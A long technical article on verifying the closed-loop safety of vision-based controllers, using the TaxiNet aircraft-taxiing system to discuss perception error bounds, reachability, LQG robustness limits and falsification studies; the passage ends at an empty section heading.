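# Closed-loop safety guarantees for controllers that rely on learned perception

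## The control loop and the TaxiNet example

A closed-loop safety guarantee is an argument that a machine and its controller will together stay out of dangerous situations. It can be a mathematical proof or a bound on the probability of failure. Most such arguments for aircraft, cars and robots assume that the controller knows exactly where the machine is and how it is moving. A controller that works from a camera has only an estimate of the machine's position, which a neural network computes from each picture. The network is a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that engineers fit to example data. Its estimates are sometimes wrong, and it is hard to show that the machine stays safe despite the errors.

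Much of the research on this problem uses the same example, TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline.

### Once round the loop

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), divides a vision-based system into a sensor, a perception network, a controller and the dynamics, meaning the physics that determines how the system's state changes over time. An aircraft rolling along a runway with a camera on its wing has all four parts.

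The aircraft's state is the set of physical quantities that determine its motion. At a steady taxiing speed, two are enough: the crosstrack error p, which is the sideways distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline in degrees. The word "error" can mislead here, because both quantities describe the aircraft's true state and not mistakes in perception. An aircraft 3 m from the centreline has a crosstrack error of 3 m however well its camera works.

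The camera takes a picture. What the picture looks like depends on the state, but also on the sun, the clouds, the paint and the tyre marks, so a single state can produce any number of different pictures. The perception network turns the picture into a state estimate, a pair of numbers that ought to equal p and θ. The difference between the estimate and the true state is the perception error. The controller computes a steering angle from the estimate, the aircraft rolls on for a moment under that steering angle, and the camera takes its next picture from wherever the aircraft has ended up. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one turn of this closed loop as

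x(k+1) = D( x(k), C( P( x(k), e(k) ) ) )

where x(k) is the state at step k, e(k) is the condition of the surroundings, P is the camera, C is everything between the picture and the steering command, and D is the dynamics. Most of the trouble comes from e(k). It enters afresh at every step, and nobody can list its possible values.

The loop also makes a good score on a set of test photographs weak evidence that the aircraft will taxi safely. Unlike in a fixed test set, each estimate the network makes on the runway affects the next image it receives. A bad estimate steers the aircraft to a place from which the runway looks different, perhaps unlike anything in the training data, and the next estimate may be worse.

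Some vision-based controllers use a network that maps the image directly to a steering command, with no intermediate estimate. A controller that does use an estimate can sometimes be converted into this kind. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a network to estimate p and θ and then applied a control law that is a weighted sum of the two. Since the network's last layer also computes weighted sums, they could merge the law into it, so that the merged network maps images directly to rudder commands. The aircraft behaves exactly as before, but mistakes are harder to find, because a rudder command has no true value to compare it with, as an estimate of p does. A network without an estimate also can't be given the test that Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used in *Formal Analysis and Redesign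 of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. To find which part of TaxiNet caused its failures, they fed the controller the true p and θ in place of the estimates, and the failures disappeared.

### Reachable sets, on graph paper

Each state of the aircraft can be drawn as a point on a plane, with p on the horizontal axis and θ on the vertical axis. The aircraft may start anywhere in a small rectangle of this plane. The two outer strips, where the magnitude of p is so large that the aircraft has left the runway, are unsafe. Running the loop for one step from every point in the rectangle, under all the surroundings that the safety claim covers, gives the reachable set after one step. Running it for another step from every point in that set gives the reachable set after two steps, and so on. The aircraft is safe for k steps exactly when none of the sets up to step k touches an unsafe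 strip.

Computing the exact patch is usually infeasible, so verification tools compute an over-approximation, a larger and simpler shape that contains it. If the larger shape stays clear of the red, so does the exact patch, and the proof holds. If the larger shape touches the red, the result is inconclusive, because the exact patch may touch the red too or the over-approximation may just be too large. The excess area also accumulates from step to step, as Cai and colleagues illustrate on a grid of nine squares. The exact patch after one step is a curved triangle. An earlier method encloses it in a rectangle and then marks the four grid squares that the rectangle overlaps. One step later, the method has marked all nine squares, while the exact patch has an area of less than three squares.

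A safety proof for k steps does not cover step k + 1. Covering unlimited time requires an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. On the grid, this is a group of squares whose possible successors all belong to the group. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) look for such a group by following successors from square to square until the group stops changing. If the final group contains no red squares, an aircraft that enters it never leaves the runway, at least in the model.

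### What a network verifier can answer

Finding a square's successors requires knowing every steering command the controller might give there, and a neural network verifier helps determine these commands. It takes a trained network and a box of inputs, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each input number, and computes limits on the network's outputs over the whole box. Users often ask instead whether any input in the box can produce an output beyond a given value. The verifier then proves that none can, returns an input that does, or runs out of time.

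This suits a controller that takes in two numbers, p and θ, because each square of the grid is a box. When the input is a picture, a verifier can still take one photograph, allow every pixel to vary by a small amount δ, and bound how far the estimate moves. But that bound only covers pictures very close to the original, and a cloud or a shadow changes a picture by far more than δ.

A safety guarantee would need to cover every picture the camera could take at 2 m from the centreline, but no one knows how to define that set mathematically. Cai and colleagues give the example of "all images with a car 5 metres ahead", which is clear in English but has no mathematical description because the pictures depend on the look of the car, the weather and whatever else is on the road. Widening the box until it surely contains all runway pictures would not help, because it would also contain pictures from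 every other position on the runway and a vast number that show no runway at all. The resulting limits on the output would be too wide to be useful.

Size is a separate obstacle to verification. Cai and colleagues report that the networks in the 2023 edition of a yearly competition for verifying neural network control systems generally had a few dozen units and at most six layers. By comparison, a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels has 216,000 input values.

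So a proof about the loop has to replace the real pictures with something we can describe mathematically, such as a limit on the perception error, a table of error probabilities or a second network that generates pictures. Mitra and colleagues organise much of their survey by this choice.

### TaxiNet and the taxi equations

Boeing developed TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The network estimates the crosstrack error p and the heading error θ from each picture taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, and a handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. The published studies run the system in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator that draws the camera's view and can also simulate the aircraft's motion. Simulated pictures come with exact values of p and θ, which makes training and testing easy. Stanford researchers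 released a collection of these wing-camera images with matching state labels, the *NASA ULI Aircraft Taxi Dataset* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021).

For proofs, X-Plane is too complicated, and researchers replace its physics with two equations. In each time step Δt,

p changes by v · Δt · sin θ

θ changes by (v/L) · Δt · tan φ

where v is the taxiing speed, 5 m/s, L is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 m, and φ is the steering angle. The first equation moves the aircraft sideways in proportion to how far it points away from the line. The second turns it. This is the geometry of a rolling vehicle and nothing more, with no wind and no skidding tyres. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues give the same equations in continuous time, together with the steering law

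φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

into which the controller puts the network's estimates of p and θ, since it has nothing else.

They print the law without units, but only one reading works. At 5 m from the line the first term alone comes to 3.7. In radians that would be more than half a turn of the wheel, so φ must be in degrees. Then θ must be in degrees too. In radians a heading error of 10 degrees would be 0.17 and would contribute less than a tenth of a degree of steering, and with one command a second the aircraft would swing back and forth across the centreline in growing arcs. (The second equation yields a change in radians, which has to go back into degrees before the next use of the law.)

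*SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for verifying networks by sampling, starts the aircraft 5 m from the line and pointing 10 degrees away from it. If the estimates are perfect and the controller acts once a second, the first steering angle is −8.1 degrees. This reduces the heading error to just under 2 degrees while the aircraft drifts out to 5.9 m. The aircraft reaches about 6 m after two seconds, turns back, and is 1.45 m from the line after ten seconds.

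Suppose the network always reads the heading 5 degrees too high. The law gives zero steering only when 0.74p + 0.44 × 5 = 0, so the aircraft settles into a path parallel to the centreline and about 3 m to one side. Nothing in the controller's input indicates the error.

### Two networks under one name

"TaxiNet" refers to at least two different networks. One is Boeing's, which *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. The other originated with Julian and colleagues, who wanted a network small enough for a verifier to handle. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the picture to greyscale, divided it into 128 blocks and replaced each block with the average of its 16 brightest pixels. They then shifted the values so that every picture had the same average brightness, which helps the network handle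 changes in lighting.

| | Boeing's network | The small network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | colour picture, 360 × 200 pixels | grey picture, 8 × 16 pixels |
| Input numbers | 216,000 | 128 |
| Structure | 24 layers, five of them convolutional (they pass small filters over the picture) | in Julian and colleagues' version, one convolutional layer and two layers of eight units, 32 units in all |
| Output | estimates of p and θ | estimates of p and θ, or a steering or rudder command once the control law is merged in |
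| Studied by | Păsăreanu and colleagues | Julian and colleagues; ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues; *SAVER* |

Papers do not always distinguish between the two. *SAVER* calls the small network TaxiNet, while ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues call their system the Autonomous Aircraft Taxiing System and describe it as based on TaxiNet. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, a joint NASA Ames and Boeing paper by He, Yu and colleagues, analyses what is evidently the same system or a close relative under the name ACT (Autonomous Center Line Tracking).

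The small network has become a standard test case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that joins it to an image generator, so that the combined network's inputs are two state variables and two numbers representing variation in the surroundings. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the taxiing problem as one of its two case studies. But it has very little in common with Boeing's network beyond the task and camera position, so a proof about the small network is hardly evidence about Boeing's.

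The requirements differ as well:

| Study | What counts as safe or successful |
|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | within 1.5 m of the centreline at all times; for starts up to 8 m away, within 1.5 m after at most 10 seconds and from then on |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | never more than 8 m from the centreline; never more than 35 degrees off its direction |
| Julian and colleagues | never more than 10 m from the centreline during 200 m of taxiing |
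| ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues | never off the runway; steered towards its centre |
| *SAVER* | within 1 m of the centreline after 100 m of taxiing |
| He and colleagues | greatest distance from the centreline below a chosen threshold, 40 feet (12 m) in one experiment |

Boeing supplied both the 1.5 m figure, which is a standard for good tracking, and the 8 m figure, which marks the edge of the taxiway. The 35-degree limit that accompanies the 8 m figure is the angle beyond which the aircraft becomes hard to manoeuvre.

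The worked run above has perfect estimates but breaks the strict 1.5 m rule immediately because it starts at 5 m. It meets the 10-second version by 5 cm and stays well within the 8 m and 10 m limits. A percentage of safe runs or a region of proven safety therefore means little unless one knows which network, motion model and line of this table it refers to.

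## Why a proof that assumes the true state fails with an estimated one

A safety proof for a controller that knows the true state rests on a short list of premises. Let x be the state, f the dynamics and g the control law, so that one step takes the aircraft from x to f(x, g(x)). Let S be a set of states that contains no unsafe ones. The premises are:

1. The aircraft starts in S.
2. The aircraft moves as f describes.
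3. At every step the controller applies g(x), where x is the true state.
4. For every x in S, the next state f(x, g(x)) is also in S.

The aircraft therefore never leaves S, so S is an invariant set. Nearly all the mathematical work goes into proving premise 4. A common method is to find a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state an energy-like number that falls at every step. S can then be the set of all states whose number is below some level.

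Premise 3 is false when the controller relies on a camera. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) models the loop with a perception module h between the aircraft and the controller, so the steering command is g(h(x)) instead of g(x). Premise 4 may still be true of f and g, but it no longer describes this aircraft. To repair the proof, we must show that f(x, g(x̂)) lies in S for every estimate x̂ that the network could report at x. We can't show this without a limit on those estimates, because the steering angle could be anything, and an aircraft under arbitrary steering can leave the runway.

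### The error as a disturbance

Write the estimate as x + e, where e is the perception error. Close to the centreline the dynamics are nearly linear, so the next state is Ax + Bu for fixed matrices A and B, and the control law is u = Kx for a matrix of gains K. Putting the estimate into the law gives

x(k+1) = (A + BK) x(k) + BK e(k)

The first term is the loop that the original proof covered. The second acts like an outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind, except that the controller's gains multiply it. A controller that corrects more sharply therefore also responds more sharply to estimation errors. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) derives the same product of gain and error for road vehicles.

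Control theorists have a standard condition under which a limit on the push gives a limit on the motion, input-to-state stability. As *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) defines it, two functions β and γ must exist such that, from any start and under any bounded disturbance,

distance from target at step k ≤ β(starting distance, k) + γ(largest disturbance)

The β term shrinks to zero as k grows, and γ is zero when there is no disturbance. The effect of the initial state therefore fades, and the remaining effect is bounded by an amount that depends on the largest disturbance. A linear loop that is stable with the true state always has this property, and γ is then multiplication by a constant. For a nonlinear loop, this property needs a separate proof, because a loop that is stable with perfect estimates may diverge when started from some states if the estimates have a small constant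 error.

### The taxi loop by hand

The taxi loop is simple enough to work out the constant. Let the constant heading bias of the earlier example be c degrees, and suppose the network also reads the crosstrack error b metres too high. The steering law becomes

φ = −0.74(p + b) − 0.44(θ + c)

and the parallel path into which the aircraft settles lies at

p = −b − (0.44/0.74)c = −b − 0.595c

A degree of heading bias thus shifts the aircraft about as far as 0.6 m of position bias. With b = 1 and c = 5, the aircraft ends up 3.97 m from the centreline, which violates the strict 1.5 m requirement but meets the 8 m and 10 m ones. If the two biases have opposite signs, they partly cancel, and the aircraft is only about 2 m off. Even with no position bias, the heading bias has to stay below about 2.5 degrees to meet the 1.5 m requirement. Multiplying both gains by the same factor does not help, because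 it leaves the ratio 0.44/0.74 unchanged.

Real errors vary, and well-timed variation might push the aircraft further than a constant bias does, as well-timed pushes do with a swing. For small angles and continuous steering, the taxi equations combine into

p″ + 0.44p′ + 0.0646p = −0.0646(b + 0.595c)

where the primes denote rates of change and 0.0646 is 0.74 × 5 × π/180. This is the equation of a damped spring whose resting point moves as b and c change. After a sudden jump in the resting point, the aircraft overshoots the new one by a fraction M = 0.0044 of the jump. The worst possible sequence of jumps raises the greatest distance by a factor of (1 + M)/(1 − M), which is 1.009. So errors that vary in any way within 1 m and 5 degrees can take an aircraft that starts on the line and parallel to it at most 4.01 m away, against 3.97 m for constant ones. With one steering command a second the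 increase is about 2 per cent.

The increase is small because this loop is strongly damped. If the heading gain were 0.1 instead of 0.44, badly timed errors could carry the aircraft more than three times as far as constant errors of the same size.

### Errors that grow with the distance from the line

The calculation above needs limits on b and c that hold wherever the aircraft goes. Such a limit is reasonable for a gust of wind, but a perception error, unlike the wind, depends on where the aircraft is.

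If the network estimates the heading correctly but outputs (1 − k)p instead of p, the spring term becomes 0.0646(1 − k)p, so the pull towards the centreline weakens as k rises. At k = 0.9 the aircraft still returns, but it needs about 66 seconds, or 330 m of runway, to cut its distance to roughly a third. At k = 1 the network always places the aircraft on the line, so the aircraft straightens out wherever it is. Above 1 the estimated position is on the wrong side, and the controller steers outwards. With k = 1.2, an aircraft 1 m to the right is estimated to be 0.2 m to the left, and its distance from the line eventually doubles every 25 seconds until it leaves the runway. The initial perception error is 1.2 m, but a constant bias of that size would only keep the aircraft 1.2 m from the line.

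On the centreline itself the error is zero for every k, so test pictures taken near the line would show almost nothing wrong.

Even a milder k makes other errors worse. With the biases b and c added, the aircraft settles at −(b + 0.595c)/(1 − k), so for k = 0.5 the 4 m in the earlier example becomes 8 m.

The proof now threatens to become circular. A limit on the motion needs a limit on the error, and the error has a limit only if the motion does. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, found a condition that breaks the circle for linear systems. Let d be the system's greatest distance from the states in its training data and d₀ what that distance would be with perfect estimates. Let R be the largest error on the training data, s the rate at which the error can grow as the system moves away from them, and G the factor by which the loop turns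 error into motion. Then

error ≤ R + s·d  and  d ≤ d₀ + G·error

Substituting the first into the second gives

d ≤ (d₀ + G·R)/(1 − s·G)

provided that s·G is less than 1 and that the resulting distance stays within the neighbourhood where s holds.

In the taxi example, s is k and G is 1.009, so the condition allows k up to 0.99, close to the value of 1 at which the loop actually fails. But the condition considers only the size of the error, not its direction. A network that reports twice the true p has an error as large as p itself, so the condition rules it out, even though the aircraft still returns to the line. Dean and colleagues also prove that, for a certain class of loops, the condition cannot be weakened without knowing the error's direction, because if s·G reaches 1, some error with that growth rate destabilises the system.

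### Errors that last

Perception errors also persist. Two pictures taken a moment apart are nearly identical, so the network tends to make nearly the same mistake on both. A 30 m stretch of shadow affects the estimates for six seconds at taxiing speed, and a camera mounted slightly askew affects them for the whole trip.

How much this matters depends on how the loop responds to slow and fast errors. Suppose three networks always make errors of magnitude 1 m and 5 degrees, with the two signs matching, and the controller acts once a second. If the signs never change, the aircraft settles 3.97 m from the line. If they change at random from second to second, its root-mean-square distance from the line is 1.2 m. If they alternate every second, the aircraft weaves by about 8 cm.

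All three networks have the same average error on a set of unordered test photographs. Engineers often model sensor noise as independent between readings, which corresponds to the random signs. For a camera on a runway, that assumption is too optimistic by a factor of about three in this example.

### States missing from the training data

Bad estimates often steer a system into states that are rare in its training data, because developers tend to collect that data by driving the system well. Dean and colleagues trained a network on about 30,000 images from around a fixed track in CARLA, a driving simulator. They then ran the car with two standard controllers designed without accounting for how perception error grows away from the training data. Both drove the car away from the training data, the estimates got worse, and the control loop failed. Controllers designed to satisfy the condition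 on s·G, which a later section explains, kept the car near the training data.

One remedy is to collect pictures from bad positions on purpose. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) gathered 10,000 simulated pictures with crosstrack errors spread evenly up to 11 m on either side of the line and heading errors up to 30 degrees either way. These pictures cover p and θ thoroughly, but they all come from the same 200 m of one runway, and the surroundings can vary in far more than two dimensions.

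### Low average error

Developers usually report a network's accuracy as an average over test pictures. An average leaves out the order in which the errors come, as the three networks above show, and the largest error, on which γ depends. Dean and colleagues point out that the usual statistical tools do badly here. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, does not in general give a reliable estimate of a maximum. Another common measure, the average over the worst few cases, needs billions of samples to support a claim of 99.999 per cent reliability.

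Tuning for the lowest average error can also make a system more sensitive to changed conditions. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) studies filters, which predict the next state from the dynamics, compare the prediction with the new measurement and move the estimate by a fraction of the gap.

A filter tuned to minimize error at one noise level can do worse than a less responsive filter when the noise increases. Suppose a quantity keeps nine tenths of its value at each step, and both the random disturbance added to it and the measurement noise have variance 1. A filter predicts each new value, then corrects the prediction by a fixed fraction of its difference from the measurement. A fraction of 0.60 gives the lowest mean squared error, which is also 0.60, while a fraction of 0.4 gives an error of 0.73. If rain raises the variance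 of the measurement noise to 5 and neither filter is retuned, the error rises to 2.24 for the first filter but only to 1.64 for the second.

Al Makdah and colleagues prove that this trade-off is strict for stable linear systems with normally distributed noise, meaning that any reduction in sensitivity to the noise level reduces accuracy under the original conditions. They use clear and rainy weather in CARLA to illustrate how the noise can change. Their title is slightly too strong, since an engineer can retune a filter once the rain is known. The theorem also covers only the estimator, and their evidence that the closed loop is affected too is numerical. Still, the theorem is a good reason not to choose a perception system by its average error in fine weather.

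### Robustness to small pixel changes

Guarantees for small pixel changes do not cover clouds or shadows. Katz and colleagues point out that they do not cover skid marks on the runway either.

Even for pixel changes within the limit δ, a guarantee that the estimate moves by at most ε doesn't limit how far the estimate is from the truth. If the estimate for the original picture is 3 m wrong, the error for the altered one can be as large as 3 m + ε. A network that ignores its input and always reports p = 0 satisfies the guarantee with ε = 0 for any δ. On the runway this is the case k = 1, in which nothing steers the aircraft back to the line. A robustness proof is useful only when combined with a limit on the error for the original pictures, and then only for pictures within δ of those.

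### Designing estimator and controller separately

It is appealing to build the estimator and the controller separately. One team builds the best estimator it can, another builds a controller that is safe with the true state, and the two are then joined. This approach is provably optimal if the dynamics are linear, the noise is normally distributed and the cost is a sum of squares of the state and the control effort. The best controller then combines a Kalman filter, which computes the best estimate from the measurements so far, with a control law that treats this estimate as the true state. Each part can be designed without the other. Control engineers call the combination an LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) regulator.

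A controller that is optimal for an exact model may not tolerate errors in that model. The control half of the LQG regulator tolerates them well when it receives the true state. The system stays stable even if the controller's commands are multiplied by any factor greater than one half. Engineers call this range of safe factors the gain margin. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the full LQG regulator has no guaranteed margin.

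His proof is a single example with two state variables:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w  
x₂′ = x₂ + u + w  
measurement = x₁ + v

Here u is the control, w a random disturbance and v the measurement noise. Let q be the weight that the cost puts on the state and σ the strength of w. The optimal control gains are both f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter gains are both d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If something multiplies the control by m and the filter's model does not include the change, the loop can be stable only if

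1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0, that is, m < 1 + 1/(d·f)

With q = σ = 1, the product d·f is about 18, so m must stay below 1.06. With q = σ = 10,000, the product exceeds 10,000, and a gain that is too high by one part in ten thousand makes the system unstable. A second inequality sets a lower limit on m, which also approaches 1. For q = σ = 1, *doyle counterexample*, an informal note of computed margins, gives a safe range of 0.92 to 1.06. With the true state, the range is 0.47 to infinity. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) analyzes a discrete-time version and finds a range of 0.9802 to 1.0007.

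The result applies to perception because, in a loop with one control and one measurement, a factor m on the measurement affects stability exactly as a factor m on the control does. Doyle's first system is therefore unstable if a neural network supplies the measurement of x₁ and its output is 6 per cent too high, or a little over 8 per cent too low. The simple taxi loop, which has no filter, remains stable for any under-reading short of 100 per cent. Adding a Kalman filter to smooth the taxi estimates might be a good idea, but the designer would then have to recompute the margins.

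Doyle showed that an LQG regulator's optimality is no evidence of its robustness, so designers have to check each case. He did not show that every LQG regulator is fragile, and he suggested that designing the filter for more noise than is actually present might restore some of the lost margin.

### The same limits with learned perception

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, tested whether such limits appear when a controller relies on a neural network for perception. In their simulated task, the controller must balance a pole on a moving cart for ten seconds. They hide the top of the pole from the camera, and a network trained on 40,000 images estimates the position of the highest visible point.

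Hiding more of the pole makes the task harder for every controller. Let a be the factor by which an uncorrected fall grows in one time step, and let z be the growth factor of a motion in which the pole topples while the visible point stays still. Near the upright position, the worst-case amplification of measurement noise is at least (az − 1)/(z − a). As more of the pole is hidden, z approaches a and this bound grows without limit.

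The table lists this minimum, calculated from the formula for their cart and pole, next to the share of 100 trials in which a controller trained by reinforcement learning kept the pole up.

| Visible part of the pole | Least amplification of noise | Exact position | Depth camera (typical error 0.03% of range) | Colour camera (typical error 0.25% of range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1 | 100% | 100% | 58% |
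| 90% | 2.1 | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| 80% | 2.9 | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 70% | 3.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An average error of 0.25 per cent is enough to make the controller fail once only 90 per cent of the pole is visible. Xu and colleagues also used robust control methods to design a second family of controllers from a model fitted to data. These followed the same trend and did worse than the first family in most conditions, but with the colour camera and 90 per cent of the pole visible, they succeeded in 31 per cent of trials, compared with 1 per cent for the first.

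These figures do not carry over to the runway, because whether an error is acceptable depends on the control loop. A pole falls faster the further it leans, whereas an aircraft with straight wheels only drifts. A constant error of 0.25 per cent of the 22 m range in Katz and colleagues' images would put the aircraft about 5 cm off the line.

The experiment left open whether a better learning algorithm would have done better. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much any algorithm can improve the result for linear systems with unknown parameters. Once N is large enough, the gap in average performance between a controller learned from N recorded runs and the best controller has a lower bound. This bound is proportional to the best controller's sensitivity to the unknown parameters, divided by N and by the information about them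 in each run. In a variant of Doyle's example, a number r sets both the measurement noise and the penalty on control effort. As r shrinks, the sensitivity grows as r^(−3/2) while the information per run stays roughly constant, so making r a hundred times smaller requires about a thousand times as much data to keep the bound the same. Giving the controller a longer history of measurements, a common remedy, does not lower the bound. The theorem covers linear measurements and average performance, so it explains the pattern in the pole experiments but does not predict how any particular image network will perform.

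A system without a guarantee can still work. *From Pixels to Torques with Linear Feedback* (2024) describes a controller that balanced a pole on a physical cart using an estimator that computes a weighted sum of pixel values. The pole stayed up even when something blocked much of the camera's view. Because everything in that controller is linear, an engineer can compute its margins with the same algebra that Doyle used. No such formula exists when the loop includes a deep network, so the limits on the network's error have to be found another way.

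## Searching for failures before attempting a proof

A single failure shows that a system is unsafe, and trying to prove an unsafe system safe is wasted effort, so it makes sense to search for failures first. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also covers the search for failures before reachability proofs.

Engineers call this search falsification. It starts with a description of the conditions to test, such as times of day, kinds of weather and starting positions. A program picks one combination, simulates a whole run of the closed loop and scores how close the run came to breaking the requirement. It repeats this, favouring combinations near those with the worst scores, until a run breaks the requirement or the computing time runs out. The perception network can be any size because the program only runs it, without analysing its internals.

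*Aero-VPA* (2026) describes an extreme case of a controller that scored well in testing and then failed in the closed loop. The drone controller imitated an expert's recorded flights with a median error of 0.02 m/s in its first velocity command, yet completed none of 60 simulated missions. The network had learned to repeat its own previous command, which it received as an input, and swapping the camera image for another changed the command by only 0.01 m/s. Repeating the previous command is nearly always right on the expert's recordings, but in the closed loop nothing corrected the drift.

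### The VerifAI study of TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues searched for failures of Boeing's TaxiNet with VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for falsification. Boeing gave the Berkeley group the network without describing its training pictures, so the group could not aim its tests at known gaps. (The published figures come from a copy that the group later trained itself, which behaved in much the same way.)

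They described the runway conditions in Scenic, a programming language in which a program defines a probability distribution over scenes. Each execution draws one scene. Their program varied six quantities:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., all times equally likely |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | none in two thirds of scenes, otherwise 25 to 100 per cent, with suitable clouds |
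| Starting distance from the centreline | up to 8 m on either side |
| Starting distance along the runway | up to 2,000 m |
| Starting heading error | up to 30 degrees either way |

For each scene, X-Plane simulated 30 seconds of taxiing. Most of these starts break Boeing's 1.5 m requirement at once, so the test was the 10-second version, which gives the aircraft time to reach the line. VerifAI scores a run by its robustness ρ, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not. For the strict requirement,

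ρ = the smallest value of 1.5 − |p| during the run

and for the 10-second version, ρ is the best value that this formula gives if the clock may start at any moment in the first ten seconds. The worked run from the first section, which reached about 6 m, scores about −4.5 on the strict requirement and +0.05 on the 10-second one.

Random sampling was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the 10-second requirement in 55.2 per cent and left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

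VerifAI stores the conditions and score of every run in a table, and plotting the score against each quantity helped identify the causes of poor runs. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway in runs that started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m. The airport map shows that another runway crosses at 1,450 m, interrupting both the centreline and the edge markings.

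At 8 a.m. TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did better. Brightness could not explain this, since TaxiNet did very well at noon. The group noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and that clouds make the shadow faint. They then ran the same cloudless afternoon twice, once normally and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. Without shadows, the afternoon scores were no longer erratic. Nothing else differed between the two sets of runs, so this is much better evidence that shadows caused the erratic scores than a pattern in a plot would be.

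A suspected cause of failure can also turn out to matter little. The group at first included a movable tyre mark on the runway, but dropped it after finding that it hardly affected TaxiNet.

### Retraining on the failures

The group then used Scenic to produce new training pictures. The first three retrained networks in the table used training sets the same size as the original. The last three started from the "new random scenes" network and trained further on its training pictures plus 20 per cent more.

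| Network | Met the 10-second requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| New random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| New evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| New scenes, weighted towards the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |
| 20% more random scenes | 85% | not given |
| 20% more scenes from a search for failures | 82% | not given |
| 20% more scenes at the crossing | 73% | not given |

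Most of the gain came from covering the conditions broadly. The evenly spread scenes were generated with a Halton sequence, a rule that fills a range with few gaps and clusters. If each figure is based on about 4,000 runs, sampling error could explain the differences between 82 and 83 per cent and between 0.6 and 0.5 per cent, but the fall from 3.9 to 0.6 per cent is far too large.

Training the network on extra pictures of the crossing, where it had failed, made it worse overall. The weighted training set improved performance at the crossing, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres there, and performance on the rest of the runway fell. After any such repair, the whole range of conditions needs testing again.

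The training pictures and the test runs also came from nearly the same description of one runway in one simulator, so the table gives little evidence about performance at other airports. Fremont and colleagues call a 14 per cent failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system.

### Adaptive stress testing of the small network

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes finding any failure from finding the most likely one. Julian and colleagues tried to find the most likely failure of the small taxiing network, which had passed ordinary tests. In 400 random runs under four cloud conditions, the aircraft had never been more than about 1 m from the line after 20 seconds.

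Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a numerical reward. The training adjusts the disturbances, not the controller. At each step, the reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. A run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty, which grows with the aircraft's final distance from failure. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure earns the highest total reward.

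Each disturbance changed each of the picture's 128 pixels by at most δ, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Because searching over 128 numbers every second would be hopeless, Julian and colleagues used Marabou, a neural network verifier, to compute which change within δ would raise or lower the rudder command most. The search then only had to choose a direction and a size for each second. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and mostly explores the promising branches.

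With δ limited to 0.027, the search found no failure. At 0.028, it drove the aircraft more than 10 m from the line in 26 seconds. At 0.040, pushing the rudder command in the same direction every second caused a failure in 11 seconds. At 0.035, a constant push was too weak, but the search found that turning the aircraft right and then sharply left took it off the taxiway. When the best of 5,000 random pixel changes replaced the one Marabou computed at the same δ, the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the line.

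In the linear taxi loop of the previous section, well-timed errors did little more harm than constant ones. Timing probably matters more here because the effect of the same δ varies from place to place. In the run at δ = 0.035, the largest change it could make to the rudder command varied from 0.07 to 0.45.

The pictures from that run suggested two weaknesses. The disturbances darkened the lines at the taxiway's edge, and the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. To check whether the gap mattered, Julian and colleagues replayed the learned disturbances from other starting points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge in the runs where it crossed between dashes, but not in the others.

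Which failure is most likely depends on the assumed probabilities. Julian and colleagues treat each second's disturbance as an independent draw from a normal distribution, and the likelihoods they report are consistent with a standard deviation of 0.01. Under this model, a sequence of 11 disturbances of 4 standard deviations each is more probable than a sequence of 26 disturbances of 2.8 standard deviations each. But a dirty lens would disturb all 26 pictures, so the longer, milder sequence might well be more realistic.

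### Searching backwards, and searching over errors

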